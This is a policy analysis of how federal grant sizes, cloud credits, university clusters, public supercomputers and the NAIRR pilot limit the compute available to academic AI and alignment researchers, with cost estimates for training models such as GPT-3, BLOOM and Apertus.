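# Compute limits in government-funded academic research and their effect on AI alignment work

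## What a federal grant could buy, and what cloud credits added

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main federal funder of academic computer science in the United States. Professors apply through solicitations, published calls that set the size and length of awards. An award has to cover the whole project, including students, part of the professor's salary, travel, the university's overheads and any computing. By 2019, computing no longer fitted easily into these awards. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, all at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, gave rough dollar costs for training several recent language models and proposed ways to reduce these costs and make access fairer.

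### Award sizes

In 2019 NSF offered three classes of standard computing award: Small (up to $500,000 over at most three years), Medium (up to $1.2 million over four) and Large (up to $3 million over five). Large awards were open only to work on computer and network systems. Robust Intelligence, the program closest to machine learning, was in a different division and offered only Small and Medium awards. The 2020 call, NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering (CISE): Core Programs*, took no Large proposals because NSF had decided to accept them only in alternate years. The call also limited each person to two proposals in twelve months, so a professor could not build a large compute budget from many small awards.

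NSF later raised the Small ceiling to $600,000, where it remained in the last call with separate classes. Under the current rules, which date from July 2025, NSF's *Computer and Information Science and Engineering* (2025) has a single class that allows up to $1 million over four years. That is double the 2020 Small ceiling but less than the old Medium one, and the annual figures have hardly changed. A full Small award in 2020 came to about $167,000 a year. NSF now describes typical projects as costing $150,000 to $250,000 a year and discourages any project from exceeding $300,000 in a single year.

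The total has not grown either. NSF expected to spend $280 million on 400 to 600 awards in 2020. The 2025 call has the same $280 million for up to 600 awards, and the program now also covers computing education and cyber-physical systems.

New professors usually seek an award from NSF's *Faculty Early Career Development Program (CAREER)* instead, which gives untenured assistant professors in computing at least $400,000 over five years. That sum includes indirect costs, the percentage a university adds to a grant's direct costs to cover overhead. The minimum award therefore provides $80,000 a year before the university deducts indirect costs. Applicants may apply once a year, up to three times in total. The minimum was still $400,000 in Stanford's listing for the July 2026 deadline.

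NSF's *Major Research Instrumentation (MRI) Program* pays up to $4 million for hardware that many researchers share. It serves every field NSF supports, so a proposal for a cluster of GPUs (the processors most used for AI) competes with proposals for microscopes and spectrometers. The odds of a large award are poor. NSF expected to have about $75 million for roughly 100 awards, and to spend only a quarter of it, under $19 million, on requests of $1.4 million or more. That would cover fewer than five awards at the full $4 million.

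Each university may submit only one of those large requests per competition, along with two smaller ones, so much of the selection happens on campus before NSF receives any proposals. UW–Madison's *NSF Major Research Instrumentation Program* put the line between large and small requests at $1 million before the 2023 revision, which raised it. NSF cancelled the autumn 2025 window and had not issued a new solicitation by July 2026. A university that missed the November 2024 deadline could not expect another chance before October 2026.

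### The price of training GPT-3

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The usual estimate of its cost comes from Lambda's *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, a technical overview by a company that rents out GPUs. It rests on three inputs:

- The total arithmetic in the training run, 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers.
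- The speed of one GPU. Lambda took Nvidia's V100, at a theoretical 28 trillion FLOP per second.
- The rental price. Lambda used the lowest three-year reserved rate it could find.

Dividing the number of operations by the GPU's speed gives 11.2 billion seconds on a single GPU, which is about 3.1 million GPU-hours, or 355 years. Lambda's total of $4.6 million for one run implies a price of about $1.48 per GPU-hour. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $4.7 million. *An Overview on Language Models* (2023), a survey, also lists the cost of GPT-3 as over $4.6 million.

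A rough check on the GPU-hours comes from *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the federal NAIRR Task Force's plan for the National AI Research Resource, a shared computing program for researchers. The Task Force estimated that machine time for 50,000 people at 1,000 hours each could instead serve 25,000 people plus 40 teams working at GPT-3's scale. The 40 teams would therefore use 25 million hours on machines with four GPUs each. That is 2.5 million GPU-hours per team, not far from the figure above.

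The $4.6 million figure is probably too low for an academic lab. It assumes a three-year reservation, which a lab that needs a thousand GPUs for a few months would not sign, and it covers only one successful run. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, warns in *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* that its own estimates also include only the compute for final training runs. A project's other costs can be large. In *The Cost of Training NLP Models*, Sharir, Peleg and Shoham (2020) estimated that one run of Google's 11-billion-parameter T5 model cost well above $1.3 million. They guessed that the whole project cost $10 million, assuming two or three runs of the large model and hundreds of small ones.

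Epoch AI notes that technology companies pay much less for computing internally than they charge customers. OpenAI may therefore have paid less than Lambda's estimate, but a university lab would have paid closer to the customer price.

Even the low figure exceeds every award described above.

| Award | Amount | Share of one GPT-3 run at $4.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| CAREER, minimum | $400,000 | 9% |
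| Small, 2019 and 2020 | $500,000 | 11% |
| Small, until July 2025 | $600,000 | 13% |
| Single class, since July 2025 | $1 million | 22% |
| Medium, until July 2025 | $1.2 million | 26% |
| Large, 2019, network and systems research only | $3 million | 65% |
| Equipment award, maximum | $4 million | 87% |

These shares assume that the professor hires nobody, pays no overheads and spends the entire award on one run. For the equipment award, we compare only dollars, since a purchased machine keeps working for years. The $280 million that NSF budgeted for all its core computing awards in 2020 would have paid for about sixty such runs, with no money left for research on the results.

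### What remains after salaries

Only part of a grant goes to computing, because most of the money pays for people. NSF described Small awards as suited to one or two investigators with at least one student or postdoctoral researcher. The budget below splits a $500,000 award over three years. Its salary and overhead figures are round, illustrative assumptions, not averages from real awards. Actual overhead rates differ between universities, and NSF set no limit of its own on them in this program.

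| Item | Assumption | Cost over three years |
|---|---|---|
| One doctoral student | $75,000 a year for stipend, tuition and benefits | $225,000 |
| Faculty summer salary | $22,000 a year | $66,000 |
| Travel and publication | $4,000 a year | $12,000 |
| Compute | Whatever is left | $30,000 |
| Indirect costs | 50% of all the items above | $167,000 |
| Total | | $500,000 |

At $1.50 an hour, $30,000 rents 20,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs day and night for about three and a half months. This is about 0.6% of the compute for a GPT-3 training run.

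These assumptions hardly affect the result for GPT-3. If the professor gives up all summer salary, the compute budget rises to $96,000, or 2% of GPT-3's training cost. Cutting the student as well raises the share to about 7% but leaves nobody to do the experiments. The assumptions matter a great deal for smaller projects, because $30,000 pays for one serious series of experiments and $96,000 pays for three.

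A CAREER award at the minimum is tighter still. With the same 50% overhead, $400,000 leaves about $53,000 a year in direct funds, which would not pay for the one student in the table. Any computing has to come from another grant, the department or money the university gave the professor on hiring. The 2025 ceiling also changes less than it seems to. A $1 million award over four years leaves about $167,000 a year after overheads, and two students take $150,000 of it. A professor could hire one student and spend the other $75,000 a year on GPUs, but few would want to, because a lab's output of papers and graduates depends mostly on its students.

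### What the Task Force's cost figures measure

A budget of $30,000 could not train GPT-3, and the best-known official figures suggest it could not train even a language model with 110 million parameters. In a box on large models in its January 2023 report to the President and Congress, the NAIRR Task Force put the cost of training a model that size at about $50,000, compared with about $200,000 for 340 million parameters and $1.6 million for 1.5 billion.

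The Task Force took the numbers from Sharir and colleagues at AI21 Labs, who drew on the company's internal data. For each size of BERT, a Google text model from 2018, they had published the cost of a single training run and a typical "fully-loaded" cost, which covered twenty runs, ten for each of two configurations of the model. The Task Force reproduced only the fully-loaded figures.

| Model size | One run | Twenty runs (the Task Force's figure) | Single runs that $30,000 buys |
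|---|---|---|---|
| 110 million parameters | $2,500 | $50,000 | 12 |
| 340 million parameters | $10,000 | $200,000 | 3 |
| 1.5 billion parameters | $80,000 | $1.6 million | Less than half of one |

The Task Force added that cost depends on the number of training runs, but did not mention that its figures already included twenty of them, so a reader would naturally take $1.6 million as the price of one model. The survey *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) seems to have made this mistake. It gave the same $50,000 to $1.6 million as the cost of a "full training procedure" and concluded that most research institutions could not afford it.

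The right figure depends on what the lab wants. A lab that needs one working model pays for one run, but a lab that wants to publish a comparison between two training methods needs repeats, because each run has random elements and a single result could be luck. The fully loaded figure is more accurate for such a comparison, though Sharir and colleagues called it a modest upper bound and pointed out that a team can save a lot by experimenting on small models before it trains the large one. So $30,000 could pay for a dozen models of the smallest size, or a bit more than half of a careful study that trains such models from scratch. The Task Force's figures reflect only the second, less favorable estimate.

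The cost estimates were also nearly three years old. Sharir and colleagues wrote in April 2020, used list prices for commercial clouds, and noted that discounts or a lab's own machines could lower the cost.

Other published costs vary even more. *An Overview on Language Models* puts the cost of training GPT-2, OpenAI's 1.5-billion-parameter model of 2019, at $12,902 to $43,008. The training took 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU chips, or 5,376 chip-hours. Dividing the two costs by that number gives prices of $2.40 and $8.00 per chip-hour, so the hourly price alone explains why the high figure is more than three times the low one.

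Parameter counts are also a poor guide to cost. The same survey lists BERT-Large at $7,000 and XLNet-Large at $245,000, although both have 340 million parameters. XLNet-Large processed about ten times as much text and used eleven times as many chip-hours, on newer chips.

By these figures, grants fell behind between 2019 and 2020. In 2019, the compute budget of an ordinary NSF award could pay for one training run at GPT-2's scale, given a good hourly price. GPT-3, released a year later, cost at least a hundred times as much to train.

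### Later chips and later models

Computing gets cheaper, and a grant would cover more of a GPT-3 training run on newer hardware. *An Overview on Language Models* gives GPT-3's training time as 34 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 GPUs, the generation after the V100. That is about 836,000 GPU-hours, roughly a quarter of Lambda's figure. At the same $1.50 an hour, which is probably too low for an A100 because newer chips tend to cost more, a run would cost $1.25 million and $30,000 would buy 2.4% of it.

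By then the models had grown. According to the same survey, training Megatron-Turing NLG, a 530-billion-parameter model from 2022, took about 2,000 A100s three months. That is about 4.3 million GPU-hours, which would cost $6.5 million at the same price. The share of the training run that $30,000 would cover drops back to about 0.5%, slightly less than for GPT-3 on the older chip.

For a more recent comparison, suppose a GPU sustains 400 trillion FLOP per second and rents for $2 an hour. Training GPT-3 would then take about 218,000 GPU-hours and cost roughly $440,000, so $30,000 would buy 7% of the training, and a professor willing to spend nearly half of a maximum award could pay for all of it. A model that needs a hundred times as much computation would cost about $44 million on the same GPU, and $30,000 would buy 0.07% of it. The speed and price are assumptions, not a supplier's quote,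 and a reader with a better price can rescale the results in proportion. Whatever the exact values, cheaper hardware gradually makes old models affordable on a grant, while the newest remain unaffordable for as long as companies increase their spending faster than prices fall.

For alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend, this rules out training a leading model from scratch to study how its behaviour develops. Researchers can still work on finished models. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model that somebody else has already trained, is in Sharir and colleagues' words "a much cheaper endeavor", and 20,000 GPU-hours is a useful amount for it.

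### Overheads and the calendar

Two features of grants make the compute line worth less than its face value. The first is indirect costs. The university charges $15,000 on the $30,000 of rented GPU time in the budget above, so the GPU time uses up $45,000 of the award. A university with a higher indirect cost rate would take more.

Timing is also a problem, because applicants must estimate in the proposal what the research will need, and in this field those estimates quickly go out of date. A three-year project that began in 2019, when GPT-2 was new and had 1.5 billion parameters, would still have been running in 2022, when Megatron-Turing NLG had about 350 times as many. A CAREER award lasts even longer, at five years. Review adds a delay between writing the budget and receiving the money, and a rejected CAREER applicant waits a year to try again.

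NSF has eased part of this. In October 2020 it began accepting Small proposals at any time, and the 2025 call has no deadlines for standard computing proposals, only target dates in September and February. Researchers now wait less time to apply, but they must still forecast their compute needs over the same period. The NAIRR Task Force acknowledged that AI workloads are "extremely difficult to estimate in advance" and wanted its own program to let researchers add to their allocations after they had started.

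A training run also has to be paid for all at once, while a grant is paid out annually. NSF discourages projects from exceeding $300,000 in any year, which is 6.5% of the cost of a GPT-3 run at Lambda's price. A professor who saved on staff for the first three years to spend everything in the fourth would go against the same guidance.

### Cloud credits

Cloud credits let researchers use a commercial provider's computers or models up to a prepaid or donated amount. Some are paid for with public money and others are gifts from companies, which affects how much they add to a grant.

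CloudBank belongs to the public kind. It is an NSF-supported service that gives researchers access to commercial clouds, and NSF opened it to applicants for its core computing awards in 2020. A request went as follows:

1. The professor chose among Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, IBM Cloud and Microsoft Azure. CloudBank's staff could help with the cost estimate.
2. The professor wrote a supplementary document that named the providers, estimated the annual and total cost at current prices, and justified the need on technical grounds.
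3. The professor added the keyword "CloudAccess" to the project summary and left the cloud costs out of the proposal's budget.
4. If the proposal succeeded, the researchers got their cloud time through CloudBank instead of buying it through the university.

Cloud costs stayed off the budget pages but counted toward the maximum award, so CloudBank credits used part of the award rather than adding to it. In NSF's example, a Small project that wanted $20,000 of cloud time had to keep the rest of its budget to $480,000. Two professors at different universities could each request cloud time, but their combined total still had to fit under the same $500,000 limit.

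Cloud credits may have saved on overheads. The cloud costs never enter the university's budget, so the university has no direct cost to add its percentage to. If it charges no overhead on them, the $45,000 that bought $30,000 of GPU time in the earlier budget would buy $45,000 of it. That is 50% more, and it raises the share of a GPT-3 run the grant could cover from 0.6% to just under 1%.

At $1.50 an hour, the $20,000 in NSF's example pays for about 13,300 GPU-hours, or 0.4% of what it took to train GPT-3. Eight GPUs running continuously would use it up in ten weeks. At Sharir and colleagues' prices, it buys two training runs of the 340-million-parameter BERT. The example suggests that NSF had data analysis and modest experiments in mind, and probably not pre-training (the expensive stage in which a model learns from raw data).

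The National Institutes of Health (NIH) has its own scheme, STRIDES, which gives biomedical researchers access to Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds. The cloud appeals to these researchers partly because much of their data is already there. The NAIRR Task Force reported that NIH had placed more than 36 petabytes of genetic sequences on two commercial platforms, and renting a processor near a collection that large is far easier than moving it. Alignment researchers rarely need to move that much data, but they lack GPUs and access to the models themselves.

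Credits from companies, by contrast, come on top of the grant, so they increase the total. Through its TPU Research Cloud, Google lends academics time on its own AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered researchers credits for API access, which lets them use a model over the internet but not see its parameters. Several companies also pledged credits to the pilot version of NAIRR. In these programs the company, not a federal agency, decides who receives what and for how long.

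Donated computer time, like grant money, would have to total about 150 times the $30,000 compute line to cover one GPT-3 training run at 2020 prices. API credits aren't comparable, because they pay for queries to a model the company has already trained. They let a researcher test how a leading model responds to ten thousand prompts for a tiny fraction of the millions spent on training it. But they are of little or no use for examining the model's internal workings, or for retraining it and comparing the versions, unless the company also offers those services.

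### Dependence on the companies under study

People already disagreed in 2020 about whether academics should rely on companies in this way. Sharir and colleagues described one camp as happy to let "the Googles of the world" train and publish large models, which everyone else could fine-tune at far lower cost. They cited John Etchemendy and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had called for a national research cloud, as an example of the other camp.

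Relying on the companies avoids paying twice for the same training run, and commercial clouds get new hardware early. The NAIRR Task Force, whose purpose was to widen access beyond rich organisations, still advised the government to negotiate discounted contracts with public clouds so that researchers could start quickly with the latest technology. An academic who refused all help from the companies in 2021 would have been studying much weaker models than those the public was beginning to use.

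The argument against this arrangement is that it works only while the company wants it to. The company can keep a model private or withdraw a version in the middle of a study. Most scientists who use a cloud can ignore this risk, but alignment researchers often study the donor's own product and may be looking for failures that the donor would prefer not to see published. They then need the donor's goodwill to continue. This can affect the work even if the donor acts in good faith, because a professor planning a student's next three years will tend to avoid a project that one refusal could end.

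The strength of this objection depends on who chooses the projects. It is fairly weak for CloudBank, where NSF selects the proposals, the researcher picks among four providers, and the provider gets a paying customer but no say over the research. It is much stronger for API credits, where one company owns the model, approves the application and sets the terms of use. For credits from a cloud provider that does not make the model under study, the objection's strength is somewhere in between, although Google is both a provider and a developer.

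A university that owns its GPUs can keep using them without anyone's permission, but it has to pay to run them. Based on the experience of other federally funded computing centers, the Task Force advised that annual operating costs should be no more than 20% of a machine's purchase price. For a cluster bought with the largest possible NSF equipment award, the limit would be $800,000 a year for power, maintenance and staff, which is more than an entire Small award.

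## What university clusters and public supercomputers could run

Besides renting GPUs with grant money, most professors could use hardware that somebody else had already paid for: a department server, the university's cluster, or a public supercomputer that gave researchers free time. Some of these supercomputers were huge. For 2021, the Department of Energy gave a single nuclear physics project more GPU time than Lambda estimated it took to train GPT-3. Grant sizes alone therefore don't show whether academics could train large models. That also depended on who could get time on the shared machines and how well the hardware suited the work.

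### Lab servers and campus clusters

According to the *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024), academic AI researchers often test a new method on their lab's own GPUs, then move to a larger campus cluster for the main experiments. The lab's GPUs range from gaming cards to a few A100s that the whole group shares. A shared campus cluster typically has a few hundred data-center GPUs.

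On a shared cluster, a scheduler, most commonly Slurm, decides when each job runs. A student writes a script that states how many GPUs the job needs and for how long, and Slurm starts the job once enough GPUs are free. A job that needs 64 GPUs at once usually waits longer than a job that needs one. Slurm stops the job when its time limit arrives, even if it hasn't finished. A training run longer than the limit has to save a checkpoint (a copy of the model and the state of its training) and resume from it in the next job.

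Many AI groups prefer to own their machines, which Gil and Jha attribute partly to conference deadlines. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences, and the queue on a shared cluster can delay their last experiments past the deadline. A lab's own server is always available, but a graduate student usually has to maintain it, dealing with failing machines and upgrading software libraries when they could be doing research.

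Some universities have bought much more. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao et al., 2024) reports that Harvard announced the purchase of 384 Nvidia H100 GPUs in 2023, and that UT Austin announced 600 and Princeton 300 the following year. If each GPU sustained 400 trillion FLOP per second, Harvard's 384 could train GPT-3 in about 24 days. But Harvard would have to give one group every GPU for most of a month to produce the equivalent of a model that was already three years old in 2023.

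### Applying for time on NSF's machines

NSF pays for supercomputers at several universities and allocates much of their computing time through a national program, which until 2022 was XSEDE. Under XSEDE, researchers who wanted a large allocation sent a proposal to a quarterly panel. HPCwire reported that in one March round, applicants requested 917 million computing hours and 150 projects received 324 million. The awards had a stated value of $16.2 million, or five cents an hour, which suggests that most of the time was on ordinary processor cores rather than GPUs.

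GPU time was scarcer than CPU time. Iowa State University's *XSEDE ALLOCATION REQUESTS* lists the time available in the round that closed in April 2021, for awards starting in July. XSEDE offered 10 million node-hours on Stampede2, which used Intel processors (a node is one computer in a cluster), and 350,000 GPU-hours on Expanse, in San Diego. All of Expanse's GPU time, given to a single project, would have covered only about a ninth of GPT-3's training.

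NSF replaced XSEDE with ACCESS in 2022. ACCESS gives researchers credits, which they exchange for hours on a specific machine at a fixed rate. ACCESS's *Project Types* lists four sizes of project. The table below converts their credits into time on DeltaAI, an NSF-funded GPU system at the University of Illinois, at about 133 credits per GPU-hour. That rate is inferred from guidance by Illinois Computes, a service at the same university, which tells researchers to use the two smallest project types for anything under 11,250 H100-hours.

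| Project type | Credits | Application | H100-hours on DeltaAI | How long eight GPUs could run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explore | 400,000 | Short overview | 3,000 | 16 days |
| Discover | 1.5 million | One page | 11,250 | 59 days |
| Accelerate | 3 million | Up to three pages, panel review | 22,500 | 117 days |
| Maximize | No fixed ceiling | Up to ten pages, panel review every six months | Varies | Varies |

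ACCESS approves small requests quickly, and NJEdge (2026) reports that most requests take under 24 hours. At $2 an hour, a Discover project's time on DeltaAI would cost $22,500. The illustrative NSF budget left $30,000 for computing over three years, so an alignment group that fine-tunes existing models could get 75% more compute with a one-page proposal. According to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, researchers receive half the credits at the start and the other half after a progress report.

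Storage can also be an obstacle. ACCESS's *NCSA Delta GPU (Delta GPU)* lists a 100 GB limit for home directories on Delta, an older GPU system at Illinois. An open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, takes up 140 GB if it has 70 billion parameters stored at two bytes each. A research group has to arrange space elsewhere on the system before it can load a model of that size.

### The Energy Department's supercomputers

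The Department of Energy made the largest awards of GPU time. Its main machine for these awards was Summit, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. Argonne National Laboratory describes Summit as the most powerful computer in the world at its debut in 2018. Summit had about 4,618 nodes with six V100 GPUs each (Elnaggar, Heinzinger and colleagues, 2020, *ProtTrans*), or roughly 27,700 GPUs.

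Researchers applied for supercomputer time through programs such as ALCC and INCITE, which supported 51 projects in 2021. The award figures below come from Argonne, the Department of Energy's *ALCC 2021 2022 Fact Sheets*, and OLCF, the Oak Ridge center that ran Summit. The last column divides each award by the 3.1 million V100-hours that Lambda estimated it would take to train GPT-3.

| Project on Summit | Program | GPU-hours | GPT-3 training runs |
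|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation of proteins and cells for cancer research | ALCC 2021–22 | Over 4.4 million | 1.4 |
| Structure of atomic nuclei | INCITE 2021 | 4.2 million | 1.3 |
| Turbulence in fusion plasmas | INCITE 2021 | 2.7 million | 0.9 |
| Tumor cells in the bloodstream | INCITE 2021 | 1.7 million | 0.6 |

At Lambda's price, the largest of these awards was worth about $6.5 million, more than any of the NSF awards in the previous section. So by 2021, the US government was already giving individual teams enough GPU time, at least in theory, to train a model the size of GPT-3.

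All four projects were scientific simulations. An alignment group would have had to compete with fusion research and cancer biology for one of a few dozen awards from a department whose research office mainly supports the physical sciences. If it had won, it would have faced the technical problem of training a language model on a machine that most people used for other work.

### Why total capacity is misleading

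Supercomputing centers distinguish between capacity, the ability to serve many users, and capability, the ability to run one very large job. Delta shows the difference. ACCESS counts 400 A100s in its standard nodes and another 40 in its denser ones. Running all year, they would supply about 3.9 million GPU-hours, more than three times what it took to train BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from 2022.

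BLOOM needed 384 A100s at the same time for three and a half months. On Delta, that would have left 56 A100s for everyone else. Delta's 3.9 million A100 hours a year could instead support about 170 Discover-size projects, and Gil and Jha note that most academic AI projects need only small or medium amounts of computing. A center that splits its machine among many users probably serves them well, even though none of them can train a large model. To address this, the NAIRR Task Force proposed a separate machine that could train a trillion-parameter model.

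GPU memory was a further problem. Each of Summit's V100s had 16 GB. GPT-3's parameters take up 350 GB at two bytes each, enough to fill 22 of these GPUs. Training also requires storing the gradients, which tell the program how to adjust each parameter, and some running averages. In a common setup this brings the total to about 16 bytes per parameter, or 2.8 TB for GPT-3. That is the entire memory of 175 GPUs, not counting the memory needed to process text. Programmers therefore have to divide the model among many GPUs, both by giving different layers to different GPUs and by splitting single layers, and then keep the GPUs synchronized.

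Training on V100s could also be unstable. BigScience, the collaboration that built BLOOM, first experimented with 104-billion-parameter models on V100s, and some of these runs broke down beyond recovery. *BLOOM* (2022) suggests that the numbers had overflowed the 16-bit format being used. The newer A100s supported a format with a much wider range, which solved the problem. An academic group using Summit in 2021 would have had to work around the V100's narrower format. Elnaggar and colleagues had similar instability there with far smaller models, and fixed it by keeping a second copy of the parameters at higher precision.

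Processors also have to exchange results after every training step, so the speed of the links between nodes matters. A seven-billion-parameter model has about 14 GB of gradients in a 16-bit format. At 200 gigabits per second, the speed of Delta's network, sending them once takes more than half a second. The GPUs sit idle for that time unless the software can overlap the transfer with other work. On Summit, however, Elnaggar and colleagues found that the time per batch rose slightly from one node to two and then stayed about the same up to 936 nodes. Their models were small enough to fit on each GPU, so the GPUs had much less data to exchange than they would have if the model had been split among them.

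Time limits also restrict what users can run. Delta's interactive A100 queues, meant for testing, had an average wait of about six minutes in ACCESS's figures but allow only one hour and two nodes per job. That is convenient for debugging, but a training run of several months needs hundreds of GPUs for many consecutive jobs, which an ordinary user cannot count on getting.

Engineering help was perhaps the hardest thing for a professor to obtain. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, argue that large clusters need dedicated staff who understand distributed computing, while individuals or small teams do most doctoral research in machine learning. Companies employ people to restart failed runs and tune the communication between GPUs. In a university lab, that work would go to the student who already maintains the server, taking time from the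 papers they need to graduate.

Gil and Jha add that supercomputing centers tend to offer fixed software and upgrade it slowly, while AI researchers want to change it frequently. Learning to use a national machine takes considerable effort, which often isn't worthwhile for a small project. Applicants also have to forecast what their experiments will need, which is as hard as it is in a grant proposal.

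### Large models on public machines

Despite all this, public machines did train some large models, though ProtT5-XXL, one of the best-known examples, was not among them. Elnaggar and colleagues, who built this 11-billion-parameter model of protein sequences, report that they trained it on Google's TPU Pods, with up to 1,024 processor cores. Besiroglu and colleagues name it as the largest self-supervised model from an academically led team, but say that the team used Oak Ridge's supercomputers.

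The team trained two versions of ProtTXL on Summit, with 409 million and 562 million parameters, using 5,616 GPUs, about a fifth of the machine. Academics could therefore get a large share of a national supercomputer for this kind of work in 2020, but even the larger version had only about one-twentieth as many parameters as the model the team trained on Google's hardware. The TPU Pods were also easier to program, since the team could spread its TensorFlow code over many of them without changing it. On Summit, it relied on an IBM communication library whose license covered only 954 nodes.

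BLOOM's training on Jean Zay, a French government supercomputer, matched the scale of GPT-3's two years after OpenAI released GPT-3. BigScience reports 1,082,990 compute hours for the final training run. These must be GPU-hours, because the total fits 384 A100s running for a little under four months. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute at six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text. By that rule, BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters and 366 billion training tokens, took about 3.9 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), roughly a quarter more than GPT-3.

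At $1.50 per GPU-hour, BLOOM's final run would have cost $1.6 million, more than the largest NSF award open to a machine learning researcher at the time. The whole project needed much more computing. The final run produced only about 37% of the project's estimated carbon emissions from computing, and trial runs and evaluation produced the rest. BigScience had applied for five million hours in February 2021, which would have cost several million dollars from a commercial provider.

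Switzerland's Apertus, released in September 2025, used still more compute. Its largest version has 70 billion parameters. *Apertus* (2025) acknowledges a grant of time from the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre on its Alps machine. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, report that training this version took about three months and over six million GPU-hours, on as many as 4,096 GPUs. At their best sustained speed of 723 tokens per second per GPU, that would be about 15.6 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, the run used about 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twenty times as much as GPT-3.

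Public machines could train large models from at least 2022, but this was still rare. Besiroglu and colleagues counted 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, of which companies alone produced 16 and academic institutions alone produced one.

### What BLOOM and Apertus had

The main advantage of both projects was that the people in charge of the machine wanted the model built. BLOOM grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, an AI company, and the two institutions behind the Jean Zay supercomputer. The project, BigScience, had 48 nodes for training and four spares, each with eight A100 GPUs, for a total of 416. Data Center Dynamics later gave the same number for the whole of Jean Zay, so BigScience seems to have had every A100 in the machine.

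The Swiss center reorganized its system around the Apertus project. It moved nodes from other users when the team had a release deadline to meet, and it extended the time limits on jobs. An ACCESS user with a Discover project can't ask for these changes.

Both projects also had a lot of expert help. GENCI's *Bloom* (2022) counts over 1,200 researchers from 38 countries in BigScience, supported by specialists from the computing center, Hugging Face, Microsoft and Nvidia. Not all of the researchers worked on the training run, since the 30 working groups also dealt with data, law and ethics. The run went fairly smoothly. One or two GPUs failed each week, but spare nodes took over, and the team could restart from a checkpoint no more than three hours old.

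Apertus had a harder time. Early runs on Alps were slow and unstable, and the causes were mostly outside the model:

- Other users' work slowed down the shared storage, so the engineers moved the training data to faster disks.
- A bug in the Linux kernel kept crashing nodes. Developers had patched it in 2022, but the version on Alps still had it.
- Control messages got stuck behind other traffic on the network, which Alps's engineers traced to a communication library and fixed with help from the manufacturers.
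- A fault in Nvidia's software made jobs crash at launch. It was occasional in small jobs but almost certain in large ones.

After this work, the system ran at about 80% efficiency on 4,096 GPUs. The paper had 23 authors, including Coles and Schuppli. Twelve belonged to the supercomputing center and four to Nvidia or HPE, which built the machine. A professor with one student could have wasted most of the same six million GPU-hours.

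The large Energy Department awards show that the government had the GPUs, but a successful run at GPT-3's scale would also have required a team of engineers, which a standard NSF award can't pay for. According to CNRS, when the French government gave GENCI €40 million to extend the Jean Zay supercomputer, it added €10 million for staff, including a network of engineers who help AI researchers use the system.

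### Public and company machines by 2026

Public machines have improved a great deal since BLOOM. The French extension added 1,456 H100s to Jean Zay. Delta has gained eight nodes of H200s, a newer chip, and charges three times as much for them as for A100s. NCSA's *DeltaAI Allocations* describes DeltaAI as a GPU-centric system. Each of its nodes has four Grace Hopper chips, the type used to train Apertus. Alps has 10,752 of these chips.

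Companies started with far more GPUs. Klyman and colleagues reported in December 2024 that xAI was training its Grok model on a cluster of 100,000 H100s. That is about nine times as many GPUs as Alps, one of Europe's largest machines for open science, has and 260 times as many as Harvard bought. If we treat an H100 and a Grace Hopper chip as equal, xAI's cluster could supply the six million GPU-hours used to train Apertus in two and a half days. The xAI figure is nearly two years old, so the gap in 2026 could well be wider.

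How easily an American alignment group can get computing time now depends mostly on how much it requests. A few thousand H100-hours require a short application and perhaps a day's wait, and they are enough for many experiments on existing models. A training run like Apertus would use the credits of more than 250 Accelerate projects. The group would need a Maximize award far larger than usual, a center willing to set aside much of its machine for months, and engineers to keep the run going.

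## The National AI Research Resource: plan, pilot and operations center

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) was a federal plan to provide much of the computing and technical support that university researchers lacked. Its planners asked for $2.6 billion over six years, most of it for computing. Since January 2024, researchers have had a pilot version, which NSF put together from existing public machines and company donations. In September 2026, NSF added a $35 million center to coordinate the pilot.

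### From a Stanford proposal to a federal plan

In spring 2020, Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI proposed a National Research Cloud that would give academics affordable computing and access to government data, such as Medicare records. Axios' *Stanford experts call for national resource for AI research* (2020) quoted the institute's co-director, John Etchemendy, as saying that researchers at a college in a state like Kansas had no way to do this work. That June, Senators Rob Portman and Martin Heinrich introduced a bill to create a task force on the idea. VentureBeat's *AWS, Google, and Mozilla back national AI research cloud bill in Congress* (2020) listed Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM and Nvidia, which all sell computing or computer chips, among the more than 20 organizations that backed the bill.

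Congress provided for the NAIRR Task Force in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021. NSF and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy launched it that June. It had 12 members, four each from government, universities and private organizations. They included Andrew Moore of Google Cloud; Dan Stanzione, who runs the Texas Advanced Computing Center; and Fei-Fei Li, who had called for the research cloud with Etchemendy. The task force sent its final report to the President and Congress in January 2023 and, according to NSF, dissolved that April, as the law required.

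### The design and its budget

The Task Force proposed a federation in which universities, national laboratories and cloud companies would run most of the machines, and researchers would reach all of them through one website. A new organization, the operating entity, would run the website, support users and allocate much of the computing time.

| Item | Cost per year | Cost over six years |
|---|---|---|
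| Resource providers | $375 million | $2.25 billion |
| Operating entity | $70 million in the first year, then $60 million | $370 million |
| Outside evaluation | $5 million | $30 million |
| Total | $450 million in the first year, then $440 million | $2.65 billion |

The Task Force rounded the total to $2.6 billion and, in its summary, put the operating entity's cost at $55 million to $65 million a year.

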